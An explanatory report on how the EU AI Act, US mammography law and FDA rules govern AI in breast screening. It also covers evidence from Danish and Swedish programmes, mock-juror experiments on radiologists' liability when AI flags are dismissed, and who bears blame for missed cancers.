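### What the EU's Article 14 asks of a hospital

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is, or helps to ensure the safety of, a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Mammography AI falls into this group. Article 14 then requires developers to design the product so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

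- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular case;
- stop it.

The developer builds some of these safeguards into the product and specifies others for the hospital to carry out. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

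Article 14 does not set a minimum number of readers for a scan. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, with some exceptions. A hospital could therefore have one radiologist read scans with AI and still comply.

It is less clear whether a hospital could leave scans unread. The article could be read as requiring that someone be able to override the AI on each scan, which is impossible if nobody looks at it. But under the article, oversight should also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a developer could argue that monitoring the whole system, with spot checks on cleared scans, is enough. Vara's certificate for clearing mammograms without a radiologist shows that device law already permits such a product, but the certificate does not oblige any screening programme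 to change its rules on readers.

None of this binds hospitals yet. The high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists medical devices among the products whose deadline was delayed by a year, from August 2027. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The deadline was delayed partly because the technical standards that developers need were not ready. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management.

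Article 14 may never apply to these products. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of medical device law that would exempt medical AI from the high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Commission could still write specific rules for medical AI later. The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the German association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money by inspecting and certifying products, but the concern is reasonable. Device law would still require evidence that the software is safe, but the explicit duties to guard against automation bias and to let people override the software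 could disappear. The full Parliament and the member states must still agree to the reform.

### One named physician in the United States

Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a qualified "interpreting physician" must read each mammogram, and the report must carry that doctor's name. The doctor must have a medical licence and specific training, and must read at least 960 mammograms every two years, about a tenth of the NHS minimum. The act does not require a second reader.

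The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the act, also decides which AI products companies may sell. It clears software that finds and rates suspicious spots as an aid to the doctor, but the software must not replace the doctor's complete review of the images. It has a separate category for triage software, which can move a suspicious scan up the queue but cannot remove a normal one from it. The workflow in ASSURE fits these rules because a radiologist read every examination and made the final decision.

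The FDA does not oppose autonomous diagnosis in principle. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. It took a smaller step in radiology when it gave breakthrough designation to Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports. Even if the FDA authorised an autonomous product for mammography, a clinic would still need an interpreting physician for each scan unless the rules under the 1992 act also changed.

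### Where AI has already replaced a reader

Denmark and Sweden have gone further in routine care. In November 2021, the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, began using Transpara to decide which mammograms need only one radiologist. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) compared about 58,000 women screened in the first year with about 61,000 screened before. Radiologists' reading workload fell by a third, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate fell from 3.1% to 2.5%. As in ASSURE, other changes between the two periods may explain part of the difference.

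In Stockholm, Capio S:t Göran Hospital, which had hosted ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023. A person still reads every mammogram in both places. These programmes reduced human reading before evidence on deaths or MASAI's interval cancer results were available.

### Radiologists' societies and the case for fewer readers

The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations in *ESR Essentials* describe AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report. The society is cautious because nobody has shown that AI improves patients' long-term outcomes. It would strongly recommend only tools that have reached the last of the World Health Organization's four stages of evidence, which requires continuous monitoring after a product goes on sale.

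The same document accepts that AI could "at least partly replace one of the readers" in double reading, provided that programmes monitor recalls, biopsies and cancers found. This is hard to reconcile with treating AI as an optional aid, because if AI replaces a reader, its output determines which scans another person sees. Letting readers overrule AI without explanation is also a problem, because a programme cannot learn from dismissed flags if nobody records the reasons.

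People who want fewer human readings mostly point to staff shortages. In *Expert comments*, collected by NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, two experts suggested using fewer human readers per case. One expert feared that without such support, the programme might struggle to keep screening everyone eligible. A commentary from Queen Mary University of London argues that the NHS invites only women in a limited age range more because it lacks readers than because it lacks X-ray machines. It suggests using AI as the second reader and having another person settle disagreements.

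In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, using AI as second reader cut total reading time by 32%, even after counting the extra arbitration. This saving supports widening the age range less than it seems to, because inviting more women also means more recalls, and assessing a recalled woman takes a radiologist far longer than reading a scan. A programme that widened its age range could soon run short of staff for follow-up tests. The saving would still help a service that cannot keep up with its current readings.

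### How mock jurors judge a dismissed flag

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on who gets the blame for a miss. Michael Bernstein's team recruited more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. About half read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and the others about one who had missed a cancer in the chest. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of a case, but the AI's result varied. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who decided against the radiologist:

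| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its normal results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct AI flag raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. When participants knew the AI's error rates, this effect disappeared for the brain bleed. It changed little for the cancer, and with about 136 people in each group, that change could be due to chance.

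Bernstein's participants heard that half the AI's flags were right. In breast screening, only about one in a hundred of the AI's extra flags leads to a cancer diagnosis, so a lawyer defending a radiologist could say that 99 in 100 are false alarms. That might persuade more jurors. But every plaintiff would be a woman for whom the AI was right, and nobody has tested how jurors weigh that against the statistics.

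Real trials also differ from the experiment because expert witnesses argue over whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, and jurors discuss the case before they decide. The percentages therefore predict verdicts poorly, but the comparison between versions is sound because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

A follow-up experiment with 282 people suggests that the order of reading also affects how people judge a radiologist who misses something. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes two versions of the brain-bleed case, and the radiologist missed the bleed in both. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of participants decided against the radiologist. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

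Reading first therefore also has a legal advantage. But it takes longer, and Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices have to weigh reading time against liability.

### Why agreeing with the AI is safer

These results give radiologists a reason to recall any patient whose scan the AI flags. A needless recall causes the patient some worry and takes up a clinic appointment, but it seldom leads to a lawsuit. A dismissed flag can become evidence years later. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep AI findings permanently with the images. It also cites a survey in which 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

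If a reader dismissed AI flags for 500 women, about 20 of those women would be diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, at the rate Warren and colleagues found in London. In about 11 of the 20, the AI would have marked the right spot. Most of the dismissals would still have been correct, but the reader cannot know in advance which 11 will look like negligence. If Aberdeen's senior readers had protected themselves by recalling every woman the AI flagged, they would have recalled 1,290 more women, or 12% of everyone screened.

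A small experiment suggests that keeping a permanent record of the AI's results influences radiologists. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with deliberately wrong AI results for 12 of the X-rays. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's results than when they believed it would keep them.

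So far, defensive recalls have not surged in screening programmes. Expert panels in Hungary, Sweden and Aberdeen dismissed nearly all of the AI's extra flags. In ASSURE, where American malpractice law applied, recalls rose only slightly, but radiologists there shared the decision with a specialist, which may have made dismissing a flag feel safer. A radiologist who has to dismiss flags alone could recall more patients, especially after a colleague has lost a lawsuit.

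Radiologists also have an incentive to agree when the AI calls a scan normal, because agreeing brings no extra blame and may reduce the blame they face. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment with 2,000 American adults, found that accepting an AI's advice about drug treatment reduced the blame on the doctor. So agreeing with the software is often safest for the radiologist, even though a second opinion is most useful when the software is wrong.

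This pressure varies by country. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that court-appointed experts decide liability in some legal systems, while the earlier evidence comes from American lay people. An NHS patient normally claims against the hospital trust, which pays any compensation. Sweden and Denmark compensate many avoidable injuries without requiring the patient to prove that a particular doctor was negligent. This may have made it easier for their hospitals to give up a second human reader, although nobody has tested that.

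### When the named reader had 16 seconds

In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan that the AI had tagged "normal". Suppose one of those scans showed a cancer that a careful radiologist would have noticed. The radiologist gave the final opinion, but the company set the threshold for the tag, and the screening programme chose to display it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls someone in the radiologist's position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system that others designed.

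Reading a screening mammogram in sixteen seconds is not negligent in itself, since most are plainly normal and experienced readers work fast. The hospital bears more responsibility if it has set a pace that makes a proper search impossible. To judge that, a court would need to know how long the reader spent on the scan, how many scans the reader had to read that day, and what the AI displayed.

Radiologists disagree about how to divide responsibility with developers. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted to share responsibility with the manufacturer. Courts have so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review of the law in the UK and Ireland. A company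 that sells its software as an aid can argue that the doctor made the final decision.

A patient could have nobody to hold responsible when the AI and the radiologist miss the same cancer. The developer can blame the radiologist, and the radiologist can argue that an AI system with a 1% error rate missed it too, the defence that worked best in Bernstein's experiment. A new EU directive on product liability may help, because it does not require patients to prove that the developer was careless. It covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients still have to show that the product was defective, and one missed cancer does not prove that, because every such product misses some.

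If a programme let software alone read some scans, there would be no individual reader to blame for a missed cancer. The programme would have to answer for its choice of software and threshold, and for how closely it monitored the results. That might be fairer than blaming a reader who had 16 seconds. But patients would need to know before screening that software alone might read their scan, and who would be responsible if it missed a cancer.
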